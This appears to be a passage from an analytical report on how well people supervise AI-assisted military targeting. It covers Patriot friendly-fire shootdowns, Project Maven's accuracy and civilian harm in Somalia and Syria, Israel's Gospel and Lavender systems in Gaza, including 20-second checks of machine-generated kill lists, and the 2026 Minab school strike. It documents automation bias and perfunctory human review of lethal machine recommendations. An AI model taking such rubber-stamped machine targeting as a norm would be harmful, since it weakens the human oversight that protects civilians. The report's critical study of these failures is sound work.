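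He traces the problem to the design. Engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there were few friendly objects it could mistake for targets. Patriot worked lower down, among ordinary air traffic. Tests had shown that its software sometimes misclassified what it tracked, and its developers assumed that crews would catch the mistakes. They never tested whether crews could, and the test findings did not reach the training courses. After the 1991 Gulf War the Army also cut training and assigned less experienced people to the crews. Crews practised fixed drills, which taught them how to launch but not how to recognise a wrong classification, so they had little basis for rejecting one.

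Hawley's team called the result automation bias, which experimenters have also observed in volunteers. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006) propose a stricter test of human control in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*. The crew must decide whether to fire by consciously working through the problem, rather than uncritically accepting the machine's recommendation.

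The argument fits the Tornado well. The British board described that crew as fully trained to recognise general types of threat, but not to spot false alarms. Training explains less about the F/A-18, because the southern battery belonged to the same force and had no known advantage except time. The crew who ignored 15 false missiles the next day had not been retrained either, but they had just learned from a terrible mistake that the screen could be wrong. Distrust of the screen is a crude substitute for expertise, however, because it might also lead a crew to ignore a real missile.

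Hawley doubts that training can solve the whole problem. In 2017 he was no longer sure what "adequately trained" meant for people who supervise such systems, and he thought it largely unreasonable to expect them to do so reliably. He is therefore arguing against the job that designers gave the crews as much as for longer courses.

### Misread data and wrong classifications

Aegis correctly recorded the airliner's climb and civilian code, but the Vincennes crew misreported both. In the 2003 shootdowns, Patriot's software misclassified aircraft as missiles, and its operators accepted the classification. A rule to trust the machine's readings would probably have prevented the altitude error on the Vincennes, but it contributed to both Patriot shootdowns. A rule to distrust the machine would fail when its readings are correct, as they were on the Vincennes. Operators need to know which outputs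 are measurements, such as altitude, and which are conclusions the software has drawn from them, such as "missile".

The difference isn't absolute. Aegis reassigned the airliner's track number to another aircraft and made it easy to attach a fighter's code to the wrong plane, which contributed to the crew's misreading of correct data. Patriot had flight data that could have shown the missile was false if anyone had opened the page displaying it in time. Better displays would have helped in both cases.

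The best judgements came from people further from the danger. Carlson on the Sides and the officers of the southern battery had less reason to fear for their lives, and each looked at how the aircraft was flying. The battery's officers had orders to launch, but they could act on their judgement by holding fire. Carlson's judgement would have been useful only if he had told the Vincennes.

### What changed, and what Hawley still found in 2017

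The Royal Air Force's reviewers called for a transponder check with a controller after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every type of transponder failure. In Iraq, the US Air Force took over all authority to fire Patriots after White's death. Hawley notes that this practically removed Patriot from combat, since there was often too little time to ask permission to stop a ballistic missile. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles, so the restriction was never tested against one.

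The Army later replaced the standby arrangement with a control called Weapon Safe, which Hawley describes in Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011). When it is on, an operator must explicitly approve each engagement, so readying a launcher can no longer start an engagement by accident. Army doctrine now requires crews to engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles manually, according to Brookings. Crews still usually engage ballistic and anti-radiation missiles in automatic mode. This allows more human review when there is more time, but it would not protect an aircraft that the software mistook for a missile, as it did the Tornado.

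Training changed less than the equipment. Instructors added scenarios like those of 2003 and taught crews to question the system's classifications. But when the Army tested new Patriot software in 2006, Hawley's team found that friendly-fire errors similar to those in Iraq were "all-too-frequent" among the test crews. The team then built a demonstration course with expert instructors and repeated practice on hard cases. Units got some of the new training equipment, but the Army did little to adopt the teaching method, which the team considered more important.

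By 2017 Hawley thought the most valuable change was the Army's acceptance that Patriot could be wrong. But courses were not much longer, and soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became fully proficient. The Pentagon required "positive human control" of such weapons but had never clearly defined it, and in his experience officials considered the requirement met if "a warm body" was at the controls. Errors like those of 2003 still occurred in tests, particularly when crews faced unscripted situations they had not trained for.

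## Performance records: Project Maven from 2017 to 2026

Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017, would put machine classifications in front of many more people than Patriot's crews. It started because American drones were recording more video than analysts could watch. In one case, five people watched a drone feed all day and still missed a lot, according to *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, an interview with Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about the programme (Bateman and Manson, 2026). CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that some drones filmed around the clock without anyone reviewing the footage. It also cites a 2022 estimate by an executive at Maxar, a commercial satellite imagery company, that one analyst would need 85 years to look through a single day's pictures. At that rate, keeping up would have taken about 31,000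 analysts working every day of the year.

### From labelling video to choosing targets

Maven's first tool was computer vision, software that picks out objects in images. For $120,000, a startup trained a model that put a white dot on the screen whenever a particular object appeared. The demonstration persuaded the deputy defence secretary, Robert Work, who approved the project in April 2017, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book. By December the software was running in Somalia, where special forces found it useless and disconnected it. They later found some uses for it. During one raid it detected a person hiding in bushes whom no human screener had seen. But more than half of its detections were wrong.

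Colonel Drew Cukor, the Marine who ran the project, wanted a map where a user could click a dot to get the coordinates for a strike. Google, an early partner, did not renew its contract after its employees protested in 2018, so Cukor took the idea to Palantir, a data analysis company. The result was the Maven Smart System, which by 2024 drew on 179 data sources at US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East.

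The Army's 18th Airborne Corps began testing the platform for targeting in 2020. In an exercise that summer, the software scanned satellite images and prompted soldiers to confirm that it had found a tank. Once they confirmed, it sent a message to a rocket launcher, according to OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024).

The corps first used the system on a large scale in 2022, to help Ukraine. The algorithms performed poorly at first on snow and tanks, and companies retrained them overnight on new satellite images. By May the corps was regularly passing the Ukrainians "points of interest", a term it used to avoid calling them targets. It shared 70 on some days and 267 on the busiest. If 20 people working eight hours had produced those 267, each point would have received 36 minutes of one person's time, minus any time spent on rejected candidates.

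### Where a person clicks

CSIS bases its description of the steps on public demonstrations and Palantir documents. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for a Georgetown University research centre, adds an account of how requests move up the chain of command.

| Stage | What the software does | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Draws a yellow box around a possible target | Reviews the label and validates it |
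| Nomination | Shows the object on a map with other data | Selects it as a target |
| Choice of weapon | Ranks available weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel | Compares them and picks one |
| Approval | Passes the request up the chain of command | Approves and orders the strike |
| Assessment | Shows sensor feeds of the result | Judges the damage and files a report |

The validation and the approval are both review by consent, but the analyst who validates a label decides whether the object is a tank, and the commander decides whether to strike it.

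The demonstrations show that these clicks exist, but not how long people spend on them. One officer described to Manson agreeing with the algorithm in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." This is evidence that validation can become very fast, but it doesn't establish that the officer accepted any errors, since a person may need only a glance to recognize a column of tanks on an open road.

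Maven has since added language models. Sean Batir, a former technology chief for Maven, told Manson that they can take in thousands of detections, find patterns across time and suggest courses of action. Anthropic's Claude has supplied this part of the system. A person can check whether a detected object is a tank by looking at the picture. Checking a pattern drawn from thousands of pictures is much harder, for the same reason that SKYNET's scores were hard to check.

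### What the exercises measured

The best-known performance figure comes from Scarlet Dragon, the exercise series in which the 18th Airborne Corps developed the platform. Probasco reports that a targeting cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of the American cell of more than 2,000 that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. CSIS quotes the same assessment, so it isn't a second measurement. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth later said the small team had outperformed the 2003 cell. Whitworth was at the time director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which produced Maven's computer vision models.

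In the exercises, soldiers found possible targets, identified and located them, filtered out the unlawful ones, ranked the rest and assigned them to firing units. The exercises began with simulations and worked up to live fire at practice targets. General John Cogbill of the corps said in a speech that the original purpose was to pass targets digitally to a shooter, "thereby shortening a kill chain" (MeriTalk, 2024). General Michael Kurilla, who championed the work, judged progress by targeting efficiency.

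Probasco describes the result in terms of speed and staffing, and gives no figures for how many targets the cell identified correctly, how many wrong labels the soldiers accepted, or how the 2003 cell did on either measure. The Army probably has some accuracy data, because a contractor, MORSE Corporation, tested the software continuously. The study was about how the Army developed the system and did not cover the details of an operational system.

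This is a missed opportunity, because an exercise is one of the few places where someone can measure a catch rate. As in the SAGE trials, the organisers know what they put on the range, so they could give soldiers some deliberately false labels and record how many the soldiers caught at different speeds. They would still have to adjust for the high base rate on a practice range.

The other widely cited figure is 1,000 decisions an hour. In 2024 Probasco described this as a rate Army leaders hoped to reach, and Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* called it the "ultimate goal". A year later, Whitworth said the system could already reach that rate. No published test accompanies the claim. If 20 people shared 1,000 decisions equally and did nothing else for the hour, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time. If only five of them were checking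 candidates, each decision would get 18 seconds.

However, the total includes decisions to dismiss a candidate, and many of those can be quick. A soldier who rejects 950 obvious mistakes at two seconds each uses about half an hour. The other 19 people would then have a combined 1,140 minutes for the remaining 50 candidates, or almost 23 minutes per candidate. So 1,000 decisions an hour could be compatible with careful checking if most wrong candidates are easy to spot and few of the 1,000 end in approval.

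### Accuracy figures and what they leave out

In tests reported by the press in 2024, Maven correctly identified objects about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps. Airwars reports that accuracy could fall below 30 per cent in desert, where weather can abruptly change the landscape, and that snow, dense foliage and decoys also caused problems. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) reports that, according to Manson's book, the first generation of models was less than 30 per cent accurate in unfamiliar terrain and at times less than 10 per cent.

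These figures are out of date. Developers have since retrained the models many times, image recognition in general has improved, and CSIS reports that "by all accounts" the platform now performs dramatically better. But neither the Pentagon nor Palantir appears to have published a newer accuracy figure. *AI at war* (Pigman, 2026) reports that both declined to comment on how Maven had performed in the Iran war.

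Even the old figures are hard to use, because "correctly identified objects" is ambiguous. If 60 per cent was the precision, 400 of every 1,000 identifications were wrong. If it was the detection rate, the software missed 40 per cent of the real objects, and the rate of false alarms cannot be calculated from the figure.

The tests also scored the software and the analysts separately, but in use the analysts check the software's labels. Suppose the 60 per cent figure was the software's precision, and analysts judged each label correctly 84 per cent of the time, whatever the software suggested. From 1,000 labels, they would approve 504 of the 600 correct ones and 64 of the 400 wrong ones. About 89 per cent of the approved labels would then be right, a higher rate than for the software or the analysts alone. If the precision were 30 per cent, the same analysts would approve 252 correct labels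 and 112 wrong ones, so only 69 per cent of the approved labels would be right.

Both results are probably too good, because they depend on analysts having as much time as they had in the test, not being swayed by a labeled yellow box, and being no more likely than usual to be fooled by an image that fools the software. A useful public record would give the precision for each type of object and terrain, the share of wrong labels that analysts rejected, and the time they took. Manson similarly argues in the interview that the assurance that a human will always decide is "not sufficient" without examples of where an algorithm is reliable and of when people chose not to rely on it.

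### Somalia before and after December 2017

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation by The Intercept and Airwars, compared how American strikes in Somalia affected civilians in the two years before Maven arrived and the two years after. Airwars records civilian harm, largely from local reports. The deaths per strike below are calculated from the totals in Bot Mutiny's summary.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
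|---|---:|---:|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, mainly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The larger number of strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and deadlier strikes for the other 19.

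The evidence that individual strikes became more dangerous to civilians is weak. The fractions imply that about nine strikes harmed civilians before Maven and just over 30 afterwards. If the risk per strike had stayed the same, a gap between the fractions at least this large would appear by chance roughly one time in four.

The rules for strikes also changed in March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, when President Trump designated parts of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". The designation removed a requirement of near certainty before a strike, according to The Intercept (2020). Donald Bolduc, who commanded US special forces in Africa at the time, said in an interview cited by The War Horse that the old standard had called for more evidence from sources such as informants, video and intercepted communications. Officers lower in the chain of command could now approve strikes,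 and the military relied more on contractors.

An analyst who had worked in a strike cell in Somalia described "almost no quality control on the vetting of the strikes", according to the Mail & Guardian. In Afghanistan, a strike normally had to meet five conditions, such as the absence of civilians. The same analyst said strikes in Africa had to meet fewer conditions, in an account published by the Rainforest Journalism Fund. Looser vetting could therefore have increased civilian deaths even without AI.

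Amnesty International's *The Hidden US War in Somalia* found that reported strikes rose dramatically after the March directive, before Maven arrived. The last eight months of Shabibi's "before" period were already under the new rules, which also complicates the comparison. Comparing those eight months with the following two years would be more informative, because the rules would be similar and Maven would be the main known difference. However, the numbers would be small, and the "after" period includes the time when special forces had disconnected the software.

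Shabibi acknowledges the investigation's main limits. The military keeps secret which strikes used Maven, and The Intercept calls it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in enough cases. The headline of its version, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, is accurate about the timing but implies a cause that the data cannot establish. The investigation is right to conclude more narrowly that there is no sign in Somalia that Maven made strikes more accurate or less harmful, as its supporters said it would.

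The counts are also disputed. Over a longer period, Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates that US action killed between 91 and 167 civilians, while the US military has confirmed five deaths. Newer data will be harder to get. *US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that US Africa Command has acknowledged 106 strikes in Somalia so far in 2026, but stopped publishing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025.

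### The Barisha strike

Maven's contribution to one strike became public only in 2026, in Manson's book. In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. While most American surveillance was focused on the compound, Maven detected a vehicle about 300 metres away that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it.

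A man named Barakat was in the vehicle with two friends. He later told the American broadcaster NPR that they were farm labourers on their way home from work at an olive press. The attack killed both friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. It blew off Barakat's right arm and partly disabled his left hand. The US military rejected his claim of harm. After an NPR investigation, the Pentagon opened a second review but never released the results.

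The software correctly detected a vehicle. If Barakat's account is true, the mistake was to treat it as a threat, and a person made that decision. Barisha would therefore count as a success in a test of how well Maven detects vehicles, and even as one that people alone would have missed.

The detection still mattered, because without it the commander would have had no possible target to judge. It came during a raid, with American troops nearby and most sensors pointed elsewhere, so the commander probably had little time or independent information to decide who was in the vehicle. Better detection had added an urgent decision without making that decision easier to get right. The car could have been carrying fighters, in which case the same detection might have saved soldiers' lives. We can't tell from one case which outcome is more common.

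### The case that speed costs no rigour

CSIS argues that the Maven Smart System can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", and much of its case is plausible. Before the platform, analysts collected information from disconnected systems, sometimes as printouts from terminals in different places. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said staff had moved detections by hand between eight or nine systems. At each transfer, staff could copy something wrongly or lose track of which object a report referred to, as the Vincennes crew may have done with the airliner's track number. A map that combines radar, video and intercepted signals also makes an independent check much quicker, so a hurried analyst is less likely to skip it.

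Cukor said that before such software, people spent 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. Taken literally, this means that a perfect data platform could have cut the 2003 cell from 2,000 people to 60 without reducing the time for analysis. The corps used about 20, so each target would have received a third as much analysis as before, unless the software did some of it. Cukor's percentages were surely rough, and many of the 2,000 may have had other jobs, so this doesn't prove that the analysis got worse. But the time saved on gathering data may not explain the whole reduction in staff.

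Commanders can also use the time they save either to examine each candidate for longer or to process more candidates. The goal of 1,000 decisions an hour and the 1,000 targets struck on the first day of the Iran campaign suggest that they have mostly chosen to process more. If so, more wrong candidates will get through even if each check is as good as before, as calculated earlier.

Some of Maven's supporters make stronger claims than CSIS. A member of the team who had witnessed a friendly-fire incident in 2011 told Manson that an algorithm would never have taken that shot, and that "the machine can't be worse than a human". The published tests contradict this as a general claim, since the analysts scored 84 per cent and the software 60. Patriot's software had also contributed to friendly-fire shootings in 2003. Another member claimed that ten civilians killed by an American drone strike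 in Kabul in 2021 would have lived if Maven had not been delayed. That is possible, because software can notice a person whom a tired analyst overlooks, but somebody would still have had to recognise those people as civilians and stop the strike.

The best evidence of rigour comes from the exercises, where soldiers did not accept everything on the screen. Probasco reports that operators switched off algorithms when they noticed that accuracy had dropped. On another occasion, soldiers saw that changing weather had made an algorithm worse and worked with its developers to improve it. But these soldiers had engineers beside them and were taking part in an exercise meant to find faults, which made it much easier to question the output than it would be in a war with a daily target count.

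CSIS gives figures for speed but none for rigour. It infers that rigour survives from the fact that the interface lets people validate the labels. Records from real strikes could be used to test the claim, but the military may not keep the ones needed. In February 2024, American aircraft struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and Central Command's technology chief, Schuyler Moore, said that Maven had helped to identify targets. The strikes killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who was standing a few metres from a parked car when it was hit. The military accepted that it had killed him unintentionally.

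The car may have been the intended target, so Al-Rawi's death does not establish that Maven made a mistake. When Airwars asked, a spokesperson first said there was no indication that anyone had used AI in the targeting, then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes Moore had described. If the second statement is correct, the military cannot compare strikes that used Maven with those that did not.

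## Insider testimony: Israel's Gospel and Lavender systems in Gaza

The US military could not tell which of its strikes had used Maven. Israel has not published records showing this for its war in Gaza either, but some of the people who checked candidate targets for its military have described how they did it. The war began after Hamas, the armed group that ruled Gaza, led an attack on southern Israel on 7 October 2023 that killed about 1,200 people. Most of the testimony comes from two investigations by +972 Magazine and its sister site Local Call. *‘A mass assassination factory’* (November 2023) covers a system called Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, and *‘Lavender’* (2024) covers the system of that name.

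Gospel proposed buildings and other sites as targets. Lavender scored people on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or of Islamic Jihad, another armed group in Gaza. A third program, Where's Daddy?, tracked people on the target list and alerted an officer when they seemed to have gone home. A strike on a family home could therefore be mistaken if the man was not a fighter, someone else had his phone, or he was out.

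### Gospel's rate of production

Aviv Kochavi, a former Israeli chief of staff, said the military had at times created 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that the new system produced 100 a day in the May 2021 campaign. But 50 a year cannot have been the normal rate, because Israel struck at least 5,266 targets in Gaza in 2014, and preparing that many at that pace would have taken over a century. The number of targets struck in each campaign is a fairer comparison. The daily rates below are calculated from totals +972 Magazine collected.

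| Campaign | Days | Targets struck | Per day |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2008–09 | 22 | 3,400 | 155 |
| 2012 | 8 | 1,500 | 188 |
| 2014 | 51 | 5,266 to 6,231 | 103 to 122 |
| 2021 | 11 | 1,500 | 136 |
| 2023, to 10 November | 35 | 15,000 | 429 |

The rate of bombing in 2023 was two to four times that of earlier campaigns. Gospel may have affected how long the bombing could last more than its rate. Officers who served in the 2014 and 2021 campaigns said the air force had run out of targets of military value within weeks. In 2023, an official in charge of the target bank said the military could now produce targets faster than it attacked them.

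The division that used these tools had hundreds of officers and soldiers, so producing 100 targets a day did not have to mean careless work. For example, 300 people working eight hours could spend 24 person-hours on each target. But one member said they worked from a checklist with "no time to delve deep into the target", and felt that their superiors judged them by how many targets they produced. A former intelligence officer said that a person looked at every target before an attack but did not need to spend long on it. Neither source gave a time in minutes, so it isn't possible to calculate how much the time spent vetting buildings fell.

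### Lavender and the 20-second check

The change in how people were vetted is clearer. In earlier wars, Israel marked only senior commanders for killing at home. For each one, an officer cross-checked the evidence of the commander's rank, found his address and contact details, and established when he was home. After 7 October, according to +972 Magazine's sources, the military made every member of Hamas's armed wing a target, whatever his rank, and the list grew from a few dozen people to tens of thousands.

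Lavender learned the characteristics of known members from surveillance data, looked for those characteristics in most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents, and gave almost everyone a rating from 1 to 100. Anyone above a chosen threshold became a candidate, and the list of candidates had 37,000 names at its longest. About two weeks into the war, commanders reportedly let officers adopt the list without examining the raw intelligence or asking why Lavender had selected someone.

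For suspected junior members, the only remaining identity check was whether the person was a man, because the armed groups had no women in their ranks. A senior officer, whom the article calls B., checked this by listening to the person's voice. B. spent about 20 seconds on each name and did dozens a day, adding nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval". Someone still had to examine the expected harm to civilians before the strike.

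Listening to a voice is an independent check, but it could catch a mistake only when a woman had the phone. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes involved a target who had given his phone to a son, a brother or some other man, and the check would have missed all of those.

A long queue does not explain the 20-second checks either. Sixty of them take 20 minutes, while an eight-hour shift would allow eight minutes for each, or somewhat less because B. had other work. Even so, 100 officers could have spent half an hour on each of the 37,000 names and finished in just over 23 eight-hour days. Another officer said that a junior militant was not worth the staff time. If these accounts are right, commanders had decided that careful checking took too much of it.

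### Who spoke, and what they could know

Six intelligence officers spoke about Lavender. All had served in the war and worked directly with AI that produced targets. Seven current and former members of the intelligence community spoke about Gospel, some from experience of earlier campaigns. The two groups may overlap, so there may be fewer than 13 witnesses in total.

| Claim | Who made it | How they could know |
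|---|---|---|
| A list of up to 37,000 people | Four of the six | They worked with the system or its output |
| About 20 seconds for each name | B. | It was B.'s own work |
| About 10 per cent of names wrong | B. and other officers | They knew the result of an internal check, but none is reported to have carried it out |
| Up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths allowed for each junior target | Two of the six | They knew the limits in force |
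| Civil defence workers in the training data | One person who worked with Lavender's data science team | Direct knowledge of the training |

Such testimony is good evidence that a practice existed, especially when several people describe it and some defend it. B. was not simply trying to discredit Lavender, since B. said a statistical system was more trustworthy than a soldier who had just lost a friend. But B. could not know how long officers in other rooms spent reviewing targets, and nobody who spoke could say how often reviewers caught the system's errors.

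The officers also disagreed about dates. One, called E., said that the mass bombing of junior members lasted only a week or two and stopped mainly to save bombs. Others dated the approval of Lavender's list to about two weeks into the war, and one said that everyone on it went into the tracking systems some weeks later, when ground troops entered Gaza. If E. is right, officers may have used the 20-second check on the full list for only a few days. Under the other accounts, it could have preceded thousands of strikes. Outside investigators could not settle this, and Human Rights Watch (2024) found it impossible to document when and where the military used these tools, or how far it combined them with other intelligence.

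### Where the 10 per cent came from

Before the military approved Lavender's list, intelligence staff reportedly hand-checked a random sample of several hundred people on it. They judged that Lavender had correctly linked 90 per cent of them to Hamas. Ynetnews, an Israeli news site, gives the same account, apparently from the same officers. Because the sample contained only people Lavender had selected, the 90 per cent figure measures its precision and does not show how many militants it missed.

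If the sample's 10 per cent error rate held for the whole list of 37,000 names, 3,700 of them would be errors. The Lieber Institute at West Point, the US military academy, uses similar reasoning to suggest that thousands of civilians may have been misidentified. It also writes of "at least 37,000" recommendations, although B. gave 37,000 as the peak. If the sample had 300 people, chance alone means the true error rate could be anywhere from about 7 to 14 per cent, or 2,600 to 5,200 names.

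The changing threshold is a bigger problem. B. said that officers attacked people with lower ratings on days without enough targets, and that a broader definition of a Hamas operative brought in police and civil defence workers. People with lower ratings look less like known members, so a larger share of them are likely to be misidentified. Suppose staff sampled a list of 20,000 names, of which 10 per cent were wrong, and a lower threshold then added 17,000 names, of which 40 per cent were wrong. The full list would contain 8,800 wrong names, or 24 per cent. If staff had sampled the list at its longest and found 10 per cent wrong, it would contain about 3,700 wrong names, and shorter lists would probably have had a lower error rate. +972 Magazine does not report which threshold applied to the sample or whether anyone repeated the check.

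Hamas's estimated size is another reason to doubt that the 90 per cent figure applied to all 37,000. If it did, 33,300 of them really belonged to the armed groups, but Israel estimated that Hamas had about 30,000 members in Gaza, according to +972 Magazine. Lavender would have had to find every one of them, plus 3,300 members of Islamic Jihad. It is more likely that Israel's estimate was too low, that Lavender was less precise when the list was longest, or that the people who checked the sample also counted some non-fighters as correct.

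There is some evidence for a broad definition. The person who worked with the data science team said the training data included employees of Gaza's Internal Security Ministry, whom this person did not consider militants. If the staff who checked the sample used the same definition, they would have counted a police officer as a correct result.

The number of wrong names also doesn't show how many people were killed by mistake. In late November 2023 the military estimated that it had killed 1,000 to 3,000 militants, so it had not killed most of the people on a list of 37,000. The sample apparently tested whether Lavender had the right name, not whether the named man still had his phone, so a correct name could still lead to an attack on the wrong home.

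### Output, demand and the rules on civilian harm

Even a perfect list would have led to many civilian deaths under the rules the officers described. Suppose the military bombed the homes of 100 suspected junior members, and each strike killed 15 civilians besides the suspect. If ten of the suspects were innocent, 1,510 civilians would die. Perfect vetting would have prevented the ten mistaken strikes and saved 160 civilians, or 11 per cent of the total. The other 1,350 would still have died because commanders accepted 15 civilian deaths for each junior member. Actual strikes may have killed fewer, but the proportion would be similar with five civilian deaths per strike.

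B.'s account also suggests that the limit on civilian deaths itself restricted attacks. After the first week it fell from 15 to five, which made it "really difficult for us to attack", because a whole family at home would exceed it. Then commanders raised it again. The limits were far higher for strikes on senior commanders. Ayman Nofal led a Hamas brigade, so the military would hardly have needed Lavender to identify him as a member. According to one officer, it accepted about 300 civilian deaths to kill him.

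Demand for targets from above was a separate cause. B. recalled superiors shouting for more targets. Another officer added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had dropped. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, cites a newspaper account of a cabinet meeting two days into the war. The chief of staff reported 1,500 targets struck, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked, "Why not 5,000 targets?" The chief of staff replied that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets.

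Ben Daniel argues that AI closed this gap and that killing on such a scale would have been impossible without it. The timing supports only part of this argument. In the first five days the military struck 2,687 targets, or 537 a day, compared with about 410 a day over the following 30 days. The fastest bombing therefore came before commanders reportedly approved Lavender's list. About half of those early targets were what the military called power targets, mostly high-rises and public buildings. Officers who had worked on such targets in earlier campaigns said the aim was to pressure civilians, while the air force's chief of staff said every one had a legitimate military purpose. Gospel may have helped to find these targets, but Lavender better explains how the military could later attack the homes of so many junior members, whom it had not routinely tracked before the war.

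The three causes also reinforced each other. Demand for targets led officers to lower the threshold, which probably made the list less precise, so some of Lavender's errors resulted from people's decisions. The officers said a fixed limit on civilian deaths saved time because nobody had to weigh each case separately.

### The military's reply

The Israeli military rejects the main claims. In April 2024 it said it used no AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist" (The Washington Times, 2024). In its fullest reply (IDF, 2024, last updated October 2026), it describes Lavender as a database that cross-references existing intelligence, not a list of people it may attack, and says Gospel only suggests objects for an analyst to research. Under the military's rules, an analyst must examine the evidence, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target, and a commander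 must decide on the strike after assessing the civilian harm expected from that attack. The reply gives no figures for how long analysts took or how many suggestions they rejected.

Much of the military's reply concerns what the rules require, while the officers described what people did. Both accounts could be true if officers skipped steps that remained in the manual. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) finds the accounts "at least partially consonant" and asks what happened after the machine's initial assessment. That is the right question, but part of the conflict remains. The officers said that commanders had authorised skipping those steps and set fixed limits on civilian deaths, while the military insists that its procedures forbid strikes by category without an individual assessment.

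The military's denial that it uses AI to predict who is a terrorist is harder to accept. In a 2023 lecture, the head of an AI centre in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described a system that found "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants and ranked them. The military then set a threshold. The lecturer may not have meant Lavender, and stressed that people made the decisions. But because +972 Magazine has footage of the lecture, it is stronger evidence on this point than an anonymous interview.

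The examination that the military calls independent may also not be an independent check. An analyst must examine a Gospel suggestion in light of the sources behind it, but needs to consult others only "to the extent additional sources are relevant", so rereading the same data could be enough to meet the requirement.

*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, suggests that if reviews were as hurried as reported, the likely reasons were automation bias, pressure for numbers and fatigue. B.'s testimony supports the explanation that there was pressure for numbers. Automation bias fits the testimony less well, because these officers said they were instructed to accept the machine's output.

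### New testimony in 2026

In September 2026 the documentary *NAZA*, named after the Hebrew military acronym for collateral damage, added more testimony. Abraham and Szor (2026), in *'NAZA'*, say they interviewed 24 soldiers, most of them intelligence officers, over three years. They had published some of this testimony in earlier articles, so not all 24 are new witnesses. Balmer (2026), in *Israeli whistleblowers detail Gaza civilian toll in Venice film*, reports that officers described an AI-assisted system that drew on thousands of hacked phones. The officers said the words "daddy's home", picked up by a child's phone, were enough to trigger a strike. This supports the earlier accounts of automated tracking but gives no new error rate.

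Israel says it makes great efforts to avoid civilian casualties and that Hamas uses civilians as human shields, which Hamas denies. The military disputed the film's allegations when the film became free to watch online in December, according to i24NEWS's *IDF disputes allegations in documentary NAZA* (2026). *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview with Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak on the German site netzpolitik.org, presents an analysis under which Lavender breaches humanitarian law. How far that applies to particular strikes depends on how officers used the system, which the two sides dispute.

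One officer in the film had far more information than a rating and a voice. He said that in hundreds of cases he heard sounds such as a man talking to his wife, a television or a crying baby, knew that a family was at home, and then cleared the strike. Asked why, he said, "You understand that the objective is to destroy." More time to check would not have changed those decisions, because he already knew who was in the house.

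## The Minab school strike of February 2026

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, American missiles hit a two-storey primary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. The officers who chose to strike the building apparently did not know that it was a school, unlike the officer in *NAZA*, who knew that families were at home. According to the Associated Press in *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026), staff had heard that Tehran was being bombed and were telephoning parents to ask them to collect their children.

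Counts of the dead run from 156 to 182. Airwars (2026) puts the toll between 157 and 168, including at least 123 children, none older than 13. In April the county prosecutor announced a final figure of 156, replacing the 168 that Iranian authorities had given earlier and that Amnesty International's *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) cites. Human Rights Watch (2026) cites another official Iranian figure, at least 175. The highest total, 182, comes from Iranian state media, which reported 168 children and 14 adults dead, according to Cohen's July CNN report, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. State media probably mistook the earlier total of 168 for the number of children. The Airwars count deserves the most trust because Airwars identified nearly every victim by name.

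### A thousand targets in a day

US forces struck over 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*. The pace then eased, picked up between the seventh and tenth days, and settled at 300 to 500 targets a day. Central Command's early figures, listed in the Jerusalem Post (2026), were slightly lower, at 900 targets after 24 hours, 1,200 after 48 and 1,700 after 72. On either count, the first of those three days was by far the busiest.

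Airwars' *Record pace of strikes in Iran bombing campaign* (2026) uses the militaries' own announcements to compare the opening days of the Iran campaign with earlier campaigns. Some of the daily rates below are calculated from its totals.

| Campaign | Attacker | Period | Targets | Per day |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Iran, 2026 | US and Israel | First 4 days | About 4,000 | 1,000 |
| Iran, 2026 | US alone | First 4 days | Over 2,000 | 500 |
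| Lebanon, 2024 | Israel | First day | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| Gaza, 2023 | Israel | First 23 days | 11,000 | 478 |
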